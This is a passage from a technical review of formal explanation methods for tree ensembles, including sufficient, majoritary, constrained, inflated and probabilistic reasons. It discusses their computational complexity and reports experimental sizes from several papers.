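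Twonorm, which has 20 features, is the only dataset whose forests differ in depth between the two papers. Its average reason contains about 12 features at depth 5 in the 2021 paper and 10.4 at depth 3 in the 2023 paper. The direction of this change fits the theory, but the figure for ring fell almost as much, from 11 to 9.6, although neither the depth nor the number of nodes changed. The two papers use different samples of instances, 740 for ring in 2021 and 200 in 2023, and this alone may account for a difference of that size.

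The exponential growth in regions that Carreira-Perpiñán and Hada found is indirect evidence about the effect of the number of trees, but their experiment does not isolate the effect of depth. They let the ordinary trees grow fully, to an average depth of 8.9 to 48.9 depending on the dataset. Regions multiplied more slowly in a second kind of forest, whose trees had a fixed depth of 8, but the tests in those trees also combined several features.

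Having more regions is a reason to expect longer explanations, but the number of regions does not measure explanation length. A forest that splits only one feature, at 1,000 thresholds, divides the input space into 1,001 regions, yet every explanation of its predictions contains at most one feature.

*Improving the Validity of Decision Trees as Explanations* (Nemecek, Pevny and Marecek, 2024) compares the accuracy of single trees with maximum depths of 4 and 20, but not the size of their explanations. It is more useful as a warning that maximum depth can be a poor measure of a tree's size. A tree of depth 4 can have 16 leaves, but those from the standard learning program CART had only about 8 on average after the researchers merged neighbouring leaves with the same class. Merging such leaves removes the simplest kind of unnecessary condition, a final test that leads to the same class whatever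 the answer.

### How the sizes fit the theory

None of the benchmark datasets has more than 64 features, so the 100 trees in a forest have to share them. An explanation cannot contain more features than the dataset has, and this limit is much lower than the one set by the paths. A majority of 100 trees is 51, and the paths through 51 trees contain up to 153 conditions at depth 3 and 510 at depth 10. If the trees shared no features, explanations would instead grow in proportion to the number of trees.

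The measurements are consistent with the theory about shared features, but they can't test proportional growth or show how many trees it takes for the growth to stop. With 100 trees, the average reason contains about half of the features, and the same might already be true with 20. The banknote data have four features and the average reason contains 2.2, so adding more trees could raise that average by at most 1.8.

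Explanation sizes could be quite different if they were measured in conditions instead of features. A binary tree has one more leaf than it has tests, so the magic forest, with 9,840 nodes, contains 4,870 tests on 10 features. Many of these tests may use different thresholds. The mofn-3-7-10 forest has 4,338 tests, but if its 10 features are all yes-or-no, as the results suggest, only 10 of those tests are different. An explanation can include at most 10 features in either forest, but the number of conditions could go far above 10 only in the magic forest.

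### One reason per instance

All the forest averages are based on whichever sufficient reason the program happened to find for each prediction, and the reasons for one prediction can differ greatly in length. It is hard to tell how far these averages exceed the average length of the shortest reasons, because finding a smallest reason for a forest is difficult.

The order in which a program tries to remove features could also distort comparisons between forests. If the program always follows the column order of the data, it removes a useful feature in the first column first and may then have to keep several weaker ones in its place. Moving that column to the end could shorten the explanation without any change to the forest. Trying several random orders for each instance would show how much of the variation in size comes from the order.

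An average over all instances can also hide differences between classes. One class can take far more conditions to explain than the other, as in the "and" tree, so the average depends on how many instances of each class are in the sample. Separate averages for each class would be more informative, especially for loan decisions and others like them, where people mostly ask for explanations of refusals.

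## Shorter explanations that keep the guarantee

A program can often shorten an explanation by removing conditions in several orders and keeping the shortest result. This is slow for a forest, because each attempt calls a SAT solver once per condition. Audemard and colleagues therefore proposed a kind of explanation that can be computed without a solver, so a program can try many orders quickly.

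### Majoritary reasons

A majoritary reason is a subset-minimal set of the instance's conditions that forces more than half of the trees to vote for the predicted class. Since these trees outvote the rest, the set is an abductive explanation.

The program drops conditions one at a time, as in the SAT-based loop, but uses a simpler test. After each removal, it counts the trees that must still vote for the predicted class because the remaining conditions contradict every path to the other class. If more than half of the trees meet this test, the dropped condition stays out. The running time grows with the number of conditions times the size of the forest, because the program checks each tree separately and does not consider combinations of paths from different trees.

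When the number of trees is even, an instance can have sufficient reasons but no majoritary reason. A forest with two classes outputs 0 if the vote is tied, but a majoritary reason must force a strict majority of the trees to output 0. If 100 trees split 50 to 50 on an instance, no set of conditions from that instance can force 51 of them to output 0.

### Idle conditions

Checking each tree separately is also stricter than necessary. Take a forest of three trees and an instance in which a and g are both true:

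| Tree | Outputs 1 exactly when | Output for the instance | Conditions that force output 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | a and g | 1 | a, g |
| 2 | a and not g | 0 | none of the instance's conditions |
| 3 | a | 1 | a |

If a is true, Tree 3 outputs 1, and so does exactly one of the first two trees, depending on g. That makes two votes out of three, so {a} is a sufficient reason. But {a} guarantees an output of 1 only for Tree 3. The only majoritary reason is {a, g}, although g has no effect on the prediction once a is fixed.

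If g instead means "g₁ to g₂₀ are all true", the sufficient reason is still {a}. But an explanation must list all twenty conditions to force Tree 1, so the majoritary reason has 21. Audemard and colleagues prove that this difference in size can be arbitrarily large in forests of three or more trees.

Their orchid forest has idle conditions too. For the plant whose sufficient reasons are {not sympodial} and {not fragrant, flowers not large}, there are three majoritary reasons:

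- {not fragrant, not sympodial}
- {one or two leaves, not sympodial}
- {not fragrant, one or two leaves, flowers not large}

Each consists of a sufficient reason and one unnecessary condition. The introduction to the 2021 version of the paper states that any sufficient reason is a majoritary reason. This example contradicts that claim, since neither of the two sufficient reasons is on the list, and the version published in 2022 drops it. Both versions also describe a majoritary reason as a prime implicant of at least one tree, but this does not follow from the definition either. If three trees test a, b and c respectively and all three are true, {a, b} is a majoritary reason but not a prime implicant of any of the trees, because each tree needs only one condition.

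Every majoritary reason contains a sufficient reason, because removing its unnecessary conditions leaves one. A smallest sufficient reason is therefore never longer than a smallest majoritary reason. The proof about voting implies that the two kinds of reason are the same when the trees share no features.

### Searching for the smallest majoritary reason

Finding a smallest majoritary reason is NP-complete, which is still hard but easier than the Σ₂ᵖ-complete search for a smallest sufficient reason. A MaxSAT solver can do it with the same lists that work for a single tree. For each path to the other class, the list contains the conditions on which the instance disagrees with that path. The encoding has three parts:

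1. Each tree gets a variable that marks it as counted. If a tree is counted, the explanation must include at least one condition from each of its lists.
2. More than half of the trees must be counted.
3. For each condition, a soft constraint asks the solver to leave it out.

In the forest above, Tree 1 has the lists {a} and {g}, and Tree 3 has {a}. Tree 2 outputs 0 for the instance. The instance satisfies every condition on the path it follows in that tree, so the list for that path is empty and no explanation can include a condition from it. The solver therefore has to count Trees 1 and 3, which gives {a, g}.

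The search can also stop early. One of the solvers the researchers used looks for an explanation that leaves out at least one condition, then two, then three, and so on. Each intermediate result is a valid explanation, so a user can set a time limit and take the shortest one found by then. The slowest step is often the last, in which the solver has to prove that no shorter explanation exists.

### Fifty attempts against one

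Audemard and colleagues tested these methods in the experiment mentioned earlier, in which they found a smallest sufficient reason for only 10 instances. For each of the 15 datasets, they trained ten forests with a maximum tree depth of 8 and explained 25 instances per forest, with a limit of 600 seconds for each explanation. Their paper describes the results for three datasets:

| Dataset | Features | Trees | Smallest majoritary reason within 600 s |
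|---|---|---|---|
| Placement (students finding jobs) | 13 | 25 | yes |
| Gisette (digits 4 and 9) | 5,000 | 85 | no |
| Dorothea (drug molecules) | 100,000 | 71 | no |

Stopping the search early worked well on the two larger datasets. After 10 seconds, the explanations were clearly shorter than the sufficient reasons, and they shrank only a little more in the remaining time. But they were still far too long to read, with most of those on Gisette having well over 200 conditions.

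The simple method without MaxSAT gave majoritary reasons that were slightly shorter than the sufficient reasons, even though every majoritary reason contains a sufficient reason that is at least as short. This happened because the researchers ran the simple method with 50 random orders for each instance and kept the shortest result, but computed only one sufficient reason, with a program that does not try to keep it short.

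The number of random orders tried can greatly affect a comparison of explanation lengths. In the earlier example of five trees without shared features, a single random order gave 6.1 conditions on average, although the shortest reason has only four. A program that tries 50 orders is practically certain to find a reason with four. The majoritary reasons and the sufficient reasons are the same sets in that forest, but comparing the shortest majoritary reason from 50 orders with a sufficient reason from one order would make the majoritary reasons look a third shorter.

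The experiment therefore shows only that a method fast enough to repeat 50 times can find shorter explanations than a slower one that runs once, not that majoritary reasons are shorter by nature. The researchers say so in the 2022 version. A program can also combine the two methods by finding a short majoritary reason first and then using the SAT loop to remove any unnecessary conditions. The result is a sufficient reason no longer than the majoritary reason, and the loop takes one solver call per remaining condition.

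*Computing Improved Explanations for Random Forests* (Bounia and Setitra, 2025) gives a better measure of how much a thorough search can shorten an explanation. Averaged over 20 datasets, a direct reason had 66 conditions, a majoritary reason from the simple method had 59, and a smallest majoritary reason, found with MaxSAT, had 29. Finding a smallest majoritary reason took between 0.02 and 22 seconds on average, depending on the dataset. But Bounia and Setitra limited the number of trees to keep the formulas small, so these times are weak evidence of how long the search would take on large forests.

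### Leaving out impossible inputs

An explanation can also become shorter if its guarantee has to cover fewer inputs. A domain theory achieves this by ruling out inputs that cannot exist. Audemard, Coste-Marquis and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging Association Rules for Better Predictions and Better Explanations*, use the example of a forest that decides on loans:

| Tree | Outputs "grant" exactly when |
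|---|---|
| 1 | the applicant is over 25 and has an income over $30,000 or, if over 60, a permanent job instead |
| 2 | the applicant has a temporary job and an income over $50,000 |
| 3 | the applicant has a permanent job and is over 25, or has no permanent job and an income over $50,000 |

The applicant is 33 years old, earns $52,000 and has a permanent job. Trees 1 and 3 output "grant", so the forest grants the loan. One sufficient reason is {over 25, not over 60, income over $50,000}. It relies on a domain theory in which an income over $50,000 is also over $30,000. Without this rule, the explanation would also have to cover an applicant who earns more than $50,000 but not more than $30,000. Tree 1 would reject this applicant, so the explanation would need "income over $30,000" as a fourth condition.

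With a domain theory, finding a sufficient reason becomes NP-hard in general, even for a single tree. The researchers avoid this by using a weaker form of reasoning called unit propagation. The program applies a rule only when the known conditions settle all parts of the rule but one, and it repeats this until nothing new follows. For example, from "income over $50,000" and the rule above, it derives "income over $30,000".

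Unit propagation misses some conclusions. The rules "a or not b" and "not a or not b" together imply "not b", since b would require a to be both true and false. But neither rule has a part that is already settled, so unit propagation derives nothing. The program may therefore keep a condition that full reasoning would remove. The guarantee still holds, because everything unit propagation derives is correct.

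### Rules mined from data

The links in a domain theory usually follow from the meaning of the conditions. Audemard and colleagues also add rules that a program finds in the training data. They accept a rule only if at least one training row supports it and no row violates it. In their example, one such rule is that everyone who is over 25 and not over 60 has an income over $50,000. Adding this rule to the domain theory shrinks the explanation for the 33-year-old to {over 25, not over 60}.

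This shorter explanation no longer mentions income, although the forest's decision depends on it. A 40-year-old with an income of $20,000 also meets both conditions, but Trees 1 and 2 reject this applicant, so the forest refuses the loan. The explanation is correct only if no such applicant exists, and the only evidence for that is their absence from the training data.

The researchers tested the approach on 13 datasets with forests of 100 trees. They computed explanations with and without the mined rules, and both times they kept the shortest result from 100 random orders, so this comparison is fair. The table gives the average reduction in length for some of the datasets:

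| Dataset | Rows | 100 rules | 10,000 rules | 100,000 rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNAE | 1,080 | 17% | 42% | 97% |
| Divorce | 170 | 10% | 83% | 83% |
| Biodegradation | 1,055 | 0.1% | 5% | 37% |
| Breast tumour | 286 | 0% | 0.6% | 20% |
| COMPAS | 6,172 | 0% | 0% | 7% |
| Balance | 576 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Median of all 13 | | 0.1% | 2% | 20% |

The 97% reduction is the largest, but for half of the datasets the explanations became at most 20% shorter even with 100,000 rules. The program finds the rules with the most supporting rows first, and the first 100 hardly shorten most explanations. The large reductions come from adding thousands of rules with less support.

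Small datasets are a particular concern because a rule can easily hold in a few rows by accident. On the four datasets with fewer than 200 rows, using 100,000 rules shortened explanations by 30% to 83%. But on a heart disease dataset that is also small, with 303 rows, explanations became only 0.6% shorter.

Before measuring explanation lengths, the researchers discarded every test instance that violated a mined rule. This is consistent with their definition, which counts such instances as impossible, but the discarded instances were real cases from the same data. The guarantee covers a new case only if it satisfies the rules, so anyone who uses these explanations on new data should check that first. The researchers suggest that users keep only the rules they trust, which is realistic for a hundred rules but not for 100,000.

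### Explanations that exist only because of constraints

Constraints can also add explanations that users would not want. *Abductive Explanations of Classifiers under Constraints* (Cooper and Amgoud, 2024) describes a classifier that outputs 1 for anyone who is a woman or pregnant. If only women can be pregnant, the prediction for a pregnant woman has two subset-minimal explanations, {woman} and {pregnant}. The second is redundant because the first also covers everyone who is pregnant.

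In other cases, an explanation consists entirely of features that the classifier ignores. One of their examples has n yes-or-no features, and the classifier outputs the value of the last one. With 21 features, the constraint is that the last feature is 1 exactly when at least ten of the other twenty are. For an instance in which every feature is 1, the obvious explanation is that the last feature is 1. But fixing any ten of the other features at 1 also guarantees the output, because the constraint then makes the last feature 1. This adds 184,756 explanations with ten conditions each.

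A program that removes conditions in random order will often return one of these. If it tries to remove the last feature while at least ten of the others are still in the set, it succeeds and ends up with ten of the others. This happens in 11 out of 21 orders, or slightly more than half. The user then gets ten conditions instead of one, and none of the ten concerns the feature that the classifier uses.

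Cooper and Amgoud compare explanations by coverage, the set of possible inputs that an explanation applies to. They reject an explanation if another one covers everything it covers and more. {Woman} covers all women and {pregnant} covers only some of them, so they keep {woman}. In the example with 21 features, only the explanation with the last feature remains. If several explanations cover the same inputs, they use a further definition to keep just one.

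This takes more computation, because checking that no other explanation has greater coverage is complete for Π₂ᵖ, a class one level above coNP. Cooper and Amgoud therefore also study explanations that only have to hold for the rows of a dataset. A program can find these in polynomial time, even for a classifier whose inner workings are unknown.

Such explanations can be wrong for other inputs. For the function "(x₁ and x₂) or (x₃ and x₄)", {x₁ = 1} counts as an explanation if the dataset contains no row with x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0. Explanations for different inputs can also contradict each other. In a dataset of animals, "feeds its young with milk" may explain why a mouse is a mammal, and "lays eggs" may explain why an eagle is not, but both explanations apply to a platypus.

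Mined rules lie between these two approaches. An explanation based on them is guaranteed to hold for every input that satisfies the rules, which includes every training row. Adding rules excludes more inputs outside the training data, so the guarantee comes closer to covering the training data alone.

### Choosing conditions and widening ranges

Users also care about which conditions an explanation contains. A rejected applicant, for example, can do something about their income but not their age. Preferred reasons are explanations that favour the conditions a user cares about. Audemard and colleagues point out that the simple method for majoritary reasons can produce them without modification if it tries to remove the least preferred conditions first, which makes the preferred ones more likely to remain.

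In the loan example, suppose the 33-year-old would rather hear about income and work than age. The program first tries to remove the two age conditions. It can remove "not over 60", because the permanent job makes Tree 1 output "grant" for older applicants too. It has to keep "over 25", because both trees that voted for the loan would otherwise reject the applicant. If the program then removes "income over $50,000", it ends with {over 25, income over $30,000, permanent job}.

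Choosing a sufficient reason by the user's preferences cannot remove a condition that every sufficient reason contains, and it can make the explanation longer. For the orchid with two sufficient reasons, a user who prefers conditions about the flowers gets the two conditions {not fragrant, flowers not large} instead of the one condition {not sympodial}.

The order also affects how general the explanation is. If the program tries to remove "income over $30,000" before "income over $50,000", it succeeds, because the higher income implies the lower one, and it then has to keep "income over $50,000". The result is again a subset-minimal explanation with three conditions, but it applies to fewer people. Cooper and Amgoud's coverage test would reject it in favour of the explanation with the lower threshold. An explanation that passes the test is most general in this sense, but it need not have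 fewer conditions than the others.

If a program works with whole features, its explanations start out much narrower, because they fix each feature to the instance's exact value. Izza and colleagues widen these values into ranges and call the results inflated explanations. In one of their examples, a model predicts drivers' accident risk. It predicts no risk for adults. For the two other age groups, juniors and seniors, it predicts a risk if the car is red, blue, green or black, but not if it is silver or white. For a junior with a red car, the only sufficient reason is {junior, red}. The program tries adding the other values one by one and keeps each one that preserves the guarantee. It ends with "junior or senior, with a red, blue, green or black car".

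For numeric features, the program extends the range in both directions. Another example is a course in which the final score is the higher of two numbers:

0.3 × quiz + 0.6 × exam + 0.1 × homework, or the mark for an optional project.

All marks are out of 10, and a score of at least 7 but below 9 earns a B. A student with 5 in the quiz, 10 in the exam, 5 in the homework and 8 in the project has a score of 8. One sufficient reason for the B is {quiz = 5, project = 8}. The program widens this reason by raising the quiz mark in steps of 0.2. At 6.6, full marks in the exam and the homework would give only 8.98, but at 6.8 they would give 9.04 and an A. The quiz mark can fall to 0 because the project alone is enough for a B. Widening the project mark as well gives the explanation "quiz at most 6.6, project between 7 and 8.8".

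Forests do not need a step size, because their thresholds already divide each feature into a limited number of intervals. Izza and colleagues tested the method on the 38 forests of 100 trees described in the previous section. It widened the ranges for all but three datasets. Each explanation took 7.1 seconds on average, and 144 seconds on average for the slowest dataset. A yes-or-no feature cannot be widened, since accepting both values would amount to removing it.

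An inflated explanation is more informative and may be easier to apply to other people, but it gives a range for each feature without removing any, so it will not help someone who found 36 features too many.

The result also depends on which feature the program widens first. Suppose a bank gives up to 10 points each for income and savings and requires 10 points in total. An applicant has 8 points for income and 7 for savings. If the program starts with income, it ends with "at least 3 for income and at least 7 for savings". If it starts with savings, it ends with "at least 8 for income and at least 2 for savings". Neither explanation covers everyone the other covers, so there is no single most general one.

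Readers can try many of these methods in the Python library PyXAI, which computes direct, sufficient, majoritary and contrastive reasons for forests.

### Guarantees that cost extra conditions

Some researchers want explanations to guarantee more than the predicted class, which tends to make them longer. Bounia and Setitra define a k-majoritary reason as a subset-minimal set of the instance's conditions that forces at least k trees to vote for the predicted class. Here k can range from a bare majority to the number of trees that vote for that class on the instance. They argue that such a reason supports the decision more robustly.

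A majoritary reason already guarantees the prediction, so forcing more trees than a majority only widens the margin. If an explanation forces 70 of 101 trees, the class gets at least 70 votes for every matching input, so someone could retrain or replace up to 19 trees without overturning the result. The margin matters to users who read the share of votes as a measure of confidence.

If the trees share no features, each additional tree adds its own conditions, as in the earlier calculations. In Bounia and Setitra's experiments on 20 datasets, the extra length was much smaller:

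| Method | Majoritary reason | k-majoritary reason |
|---|---|---|
| Simple method | 58.8 conditions | 62.3 conditions |
| Smallest, with MaxSAT | 28.8 conditions | 30.2 conditions |

The averages increase by 3.5 and 1.4 conditions, slightly less than the 4 and 1.8 stated in the paper's text. Shared conditions are a likely cause of these small increases, but the researchers also chose k at random for each instance. If the vote was close, k could hardly exceed a bare majority, so the two kinds of reason were nearly the same. Separate results for each value of k would show more clearly how many conditions a wider margin adds.

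For boosted trees, Chagas and colleagues compute explanations that guarantee a level of confidence. They first define the minimum confidence threshold of an ordinary explanation as the model's lowest confidence on any input that matches it. Computing this threshold is an optimisation problem because the solver must find the matching input whose total leaf weight is closest to the other class.

To guarantee a higher level, the program can use the same loop as before with a stricter test. The model converts a total S into a confidence for the positive class with the formula

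p = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˢ).

A total of 0 corresponds to 50% confidence, and about 2.2 corresponds to 90%. For an ordinary explanation of a positive prediction, the solver looks for a matching input with a total below 0. If the user wants at least 90% confidence, it looks for one with a total below 2.2. Such inputs are easier to find, so the program can remove fewer conditions.

Every explanation with a confidence guarantee also meets the ordinary test, so the smallest such explanation cannot be shorter than the smallest ordinary one. The guaranteed level cannot exceed the model's confidence for the instance itself, since the instance always matches its own explanation. If the model is only 70% confident about an applicant, even the complete list of the applicant's features cannot guarantee 90% confidence.

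## Shorter explanations that hold for most inputs

Some conditions in a sufficient reason may be there only to exclude a few rare exceptions. A probabilistic reason may leave such exceptions in. To test one, a program fixes some of the instance's conditions and draws all the others at random. The model must then keep its prediction with at least a chosen probability, written δ. If v is the instance, f the model and X the set of fixed conditions, the requirement is:

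P(f(x) = f(v), given that x agrees with v on X) ≥ δ.

With δ = 1, this is the definition of an abductive explanation. Wäldchen, Macdonald and colleagues (2021), in *The Computational Complexity of Understanding Binary Classifier Decisions*, introduced the general version under the name "δ-relevant set". They assume binary features that are independent and equally likely to take either value, so the probability is the share of matching inputs that get the same class as the instance. They had in mind large inputs such as images, where changing a small patch can often change the prediction. A sufficient reason may therefore have to cover much of the image even if the object in it is small.

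### Adding a condition can lower the share

Adding a condition to an explanation can weaken a probabilistic guarantee, though never a full one. For example, the function "x₂ or not x₁" outputs 1 for the instance (1, 1) and outputs 0 only for (1, 0).

| Fixed conditions | Matching inputs | Share with output 1 |
|---|---|---|
| none | 4 | 75% |
| x₁ = 1 | 2 | 50% |
| x₂ = 1 | 2 | 100% |
| both | 1 | 100% |

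Fixing x₁ removes two inputs with output 1 and keeps the exception. This causes trouble for programs that drop one condition at a time. Suppose δ is 75%, so the empty set qualifies. A program that first tries to remove x₂ has to put it back, because x₁ alone gives only 50%. It then removes x₁ and ends the pass with {x₂}. One pass is enough when δ is 100%, but here the program needs a second pass to remove x₂ as well.

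Removing one condition at a time can miss a smaller explanation, even over several passes. *On Computing Probabilistic Explanations for Decision Trees* includes a function of three features that outputs 0 exactly when two of them are 1. For the instance (1, 1, 1), the share of inputs with the same output is 100% with all three features fixed, 50% with one or two fixed, and 62.5% with none fixed. If the required share δ is 62.5%, the empty set qualifies, but a program that starts with all three conditions cannot drop any of them, because dropping one lowers the share to 50%. Researchers call such a set locally minimal. To rule out a smaller set, a program may have to try removing several conditions at once, and the number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of conditions.

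The definition allows an empty explanation whenever at least a fraction δ of all inputs get the predicted class. The user then learns only that the class is this common.

### Counting the matching inputs

To check a single set, a program has to find its share. This is quick for one tree because each input follows exactly one path, so the program can count the inputs on each path separately and add the counts. The count for a path is the product, over all features, of the number of values that both the path and the fixed conditions allow.

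Izza, Ignatiev and colleagues (2022), in *Provably Precise, Succinct and Efficient Explanations for Decision Trees*, give an example with two features that take four values each and a third that takes two. The instance is (4, 4, 2) and its class is 1. Fixing only the third feature leaves 16 inputs:

| Class at the end of the path | Values allowed for x₁ | Values allowed for x₂ | Inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
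| 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| 1 | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| 1 | 3 | 3 | 9 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The tree's fifth path requires the other value of x₃, so no matching input follows that path. The share is 15/16, or 93.75%, so x₃ is enough on its own when δ = 93%, but a full guarantee requires a second feature.

In a forest, each input follows one path in every tree, so the counts for different trees overlap. A program can easily compute the share of matching inputs for which each tree outputs "yes", but these shares do not determine how often a majority of the trees output "yes". If three trees each output "yes" for half of the matching inputs, the forest may output "yes" for anything from 25% to 75% of them, depending on how the trees' "yes" votes coincide. Finding the exact figure amounts to counting all the solutions of a logical formula, which is generally much harder than deciding whether it has one.

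### How hard the search is

Wäldchen and colleagues studied Boolean circuits, which are networks of "and", "or" and "not" gates. They proved that deciding whether a prediction has a probabilistic reason with at most k conditions is NP^PP-complete for every fixed δ between 0 and 1. The NP part comes from choosing the conditions, and the PP part from checking whether the prediction stays the same for a large enough share of the inputs that meet them. PP is the class of problems that amount to deciding whether more than half of all possibilities pass a test.

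Even approximating the smallest reason is hard. With d features, the full list of conditions is at most d times as long as the smallest non-empty reason. Unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a factor of d^(1−α) for any α above 0, so none can guarantee a result much better than the full list. This remains true even if the algorithm may accept sets whose share is slightly below δ. Sampling can then be used to check a set, but finding a short one is still hard.

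*On Computing Probabilistic Explanations for Decision Trees* proves that finding a smallest probabilistic reason is NP-hard for every fixed δ, even for single trees, where counting is easy. More surprisingly, it also shows that finding a subset-minimal reason, which takes polynomial time with a full guarantee, becomes NP-hard if the user may choose any δ.

The proof uses formulas whose clauses have at most two conditions each. Some variables are fixed and the others are random, and the problem is to decide whether some of the fixed variables can also be made random without lowering the average number of satisfied clauses. The proof establishes that this problem is NP-hard, then constructs a tree whose share always equals that average divided by the number of clauses. Making a fixed variable random corresponds to dropping a condition from the explanation.

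This difficulty does not arise for monotone trees, in which changing a feature from 0 to 1 never changes the output from 1 to 0. For a positive prediction, fixing a feature at 1 therefore never lowers the share, and fixing one at 0 never raises it. Dropping conditions one at a time until no more can be dropped thus gives a subset-minimal reason.

Bassan, Huang and Katz (2026), in *Unifying Formal Explanations*, studied the case where the random inputs come from a fixed dataset. A program can then compute a set's share by running the model on the matching rows. For tree ensembles, finding a subset-minimal reason for one prediction is still NP-hard, so counting is not the only source of difficulty. Unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can find a reason within any bounded factor of the smallest, even if the dataset has only one row.

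They also define a global version, which fixes the same features for every instance and averages the share over all instances. This average never falls when a feature is added. For "x₂ or not x₁", the average is 62.5% with nothing fixed, 75% with either feature fixed and 100% with both. Dropping features one at a time therefore works, and it takes polynomial time for any model and a fixed dataset. But the result shows which features the model relies on overall, so it is of limited use to someone asking why a bank refused their loan.

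### Results for single trees

Izza and colleagues tested two methods for trees. The fast one starts with the features on the instance's path, sorts them by how much the share falls without each, and drops the least important ones first. The slow one expresses the path counts as arithmetic constraints and has an SMT solver find the smallest set. They trained trees of depth up to 16 on seven datasets and explained up to 500 predictions per tree. The table gives the average number of features in a smallest reason:

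| Dataset | δ = 100% | δ = 95% | δ = 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult (incomes) | 6.8 | 6.2 | 5.6 |
| Dermatology | 4.4 | 4.1 | 4.0 |
| Kr-vs-kp (chess endgames) | 4.8 | 3.9 | 3.2 |
| Letter | 8.2 | 8.0 | 7.7 |
| Soybean | 6.4 | 6.4 | 6.1 |
| Spambase | 7.4 | 3.7 | 2.4 |
| Texture | 6.2 | 5.4 | 5.4 |

Explanations shorten most on spambase. For the 254 emails whose sufficient reason has more than seven features, the average size falls from 10.0 features to 5.1 at δ = 95%, and the shorter sets hold for 95.9% of matching inputs on average. On the other six datasets, accepting 5% of exceptions shortens the reasons by at most 19%, and not at all on soybean.

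The fast method took about 0.01 seconds per prediction, while the solver averaged up to 18 seconds. On every dataset, at least 96% of the fast method's results were subset-minimal, so the theoretical hardness rarely mattered for these trees. The researchers also ran Anchors with a target of 95%. Even when they gave it uniformly drawn inputs, to match how they measured the share, its explanations averaged at least 95% on only one dataset. On the texture dataset, they averaged 32%.

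A user can also choose the length of the explanation instead of δ. Bounia's *Enhancing the Intelligibility of Boolean Decision Trees* describes a method that starts with no conditions and repeatedly adds the one that raises the share most. In one example, a tree grants a loan to an applicant who is under 40, has a permanent contract and a good income, and has repaid an earlier loan. For a two-condition explanation, the program picks the contract and then the repaid loan. These happen to guarantee the decision, while the contract and the applicant's age would give only 75%.

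Bounia compared the method with a SAT-based search for the best share at the same length. When the method started from the path, its share was on average within half a percentage point of the SAT search's on 15 of 18 datasets. On the other three, the average gap was as large as 12 points, but the comparison is unreliable there because the SAT search sometimes ran out of time. Bounia's method took at most half a second per prediction on average, and the SAT search up to 25 minutes.

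### Results for forests

For forests, *Locally-Minimal Probabilistic Explanations* replaces exact counting with sampling. The program first computes an ordinary sufficient reason. It then tries to drop each feature in turn, draws random inputs that match the remaining ones, and runs them through the forest. The number of draws depends on the accuracy required and not on the number of trees. To be within one percentage point of the true share with 95% certainty, the program needs

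ln(2/0.05) / (2 × 0.01²) ≈ 18,445

inputs. If it makes 20 such checks and all of them have to be right with 95% certainty, it needs about 33,400 inputs for each. The explanation then carries two probabilities, one for the share of inputs and one for the estimate of that share.

The published algorithm makes only one pass, so its result may not be locally minimal despite the name, as the example "x₂ or not x₁" shows. The order of removal also matters. In an example from the paper with δ = 70%, {x₃} has a share of exactly 70% and {x₁, x₂} has 75%. A program that drops x₃ first is left with {x₁, x₂} and cannot shorten it.

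The researchers tested the method on 17 datasets with δ = 95%. The table counts features, and the last column gives the average share of matching inputs that keep the prediction:

| Dataset | Features in the data | Sufficient reason | Probabilistic reason | Average share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 12 | 5.6 | 3.2 | 97% |
| Agaricus | 22 | 10.0 | 3.3 | 96% |
| COMPAS | 11 | 5.6 | 3.6 | 97% |
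| German | 21 | 12.3 | 3.2 | 97% |
| Heart-c | 13 | 5.5 | 3.0 | 97% |
| Ionosphere | 34 | 21.5 | 2.9 | 96% |
| Kr-vs-kp | 36 | 8.1 | 3.5 | 98% |
| Lending | 9 | 2.2 | 1.7 | 99% |
| Mofn-3-7-10 | 10 | 3.1 | 2.8 | 99% |
| Mushroom | 22 | 9.2 | 4.2 | 97% |
| Parity5+5 | 10 | 6.8 | 6.4 | 99% |
| Recidivism | 15 | 7.9 | 5.8 | 97% |
| Segmentation | 19 | 8.1 | 4.9 | 98% |
| Soybean | 35 | 15.6 | 8.9 | 97% |
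| Tic-tac-toe | 9 | 5.0 | 3.3 | 97% |
| Twonorm | 20 | 10.4 | 4.4 | 97% |
| Vote | 16 | 5.6 | 2.6 | 98% |

Across the 17 datasets, the average falls from 8.4 features to 4.0. On ionosphere, about 19 of the 21.5 features in a sufficient reason serve only to exclude the last 4% of inputs. Accepting 5% of exceptions hardly helps on parity5+5, because releasing any relevant feature of a parity function reduces the share of inputs for which the explanation holds to 50%.

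Lowering δ shortens explanations much more for forests than for single trees. On soybean, the average explanation for a tree stays at 6.4 features when δ falls to 95%, while the average for a forest falls from 15.6 to 8.9. This agrees with the earlier example of 101 single-test trees, in which 20 conditions settled the prediction for 99% of the inputs and a full guarantee took 51. Much of the extra length of a forest's explanation seems to come from rare combinations of votes.

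The method took between 0.1 and 6.6 seconds per prediction on average. For single trees, where exact answers are available, its explanations averaged within 0.2 features of the smallest possible size on eight datasets. The forests have no exact answers to compare against. Another version of the method started from a larger set, made up of every feature that occurs in some sufficient reason, and removed features in a different order. The sizes hardly changed on most datasets, but on twonorm the average was 8.1 features instead of 4.4.

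### Counting tree by tree

Bounia and Setitra avoid counting inputs for the whole forest at once. They define a δ-probable majoritary reason as a set of conditions under which more than half of the trees each output the predicted class for at least a fraction δ of the matching inputs. Dropping any single condition must break this property. A program can check the property quickly because it counts inputs within one tree at a time. Finding the smallest such set is still NP-hard, because the problem is already NP-hard for a single tree, which is a forest of size one.

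In their example, three trees use four yes-or-no features to decide whether to grant a loan, and the applicant has the value 1 for each feature. Fixing x₁ and x₄ leaves four possible inputs. The first and third trees output "grant" for 75% of these inputs, and the second does so for 100%. The set {x₁, x₄} is therefore a 0.75-probable majoritary reason, while the smallest majoritary reasons have three conditions.

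For this forest, however, the two conditions guarantee the loan. The first and third trees each output "refuse" for one of the four inputs, but not the same one, so at least two trees output "grant" for every input. The 75% figure applies to single trees, while the forest outputs "grant" for 100% of the inputs.

The forest's share can also be far below δ. Suppose 101 trees that share no features vote 51 to 50. With a set of conditions fixed, each of the 51 trees outputs the predicted class for 15 out of 16 matching inputs, and the other 50 trees never do. The set passes the test for δ = 90%, but the forest keeps its prediction only when all 51 trees agree, which happens for (15/16)⁵¹, or about 3.7%, of these inputs. Bounia and Setitra point out that their notion differs from a probabilistic reason for the forest. Anyone who uses it should also estimate the forest's own share, for instance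 by sampling.

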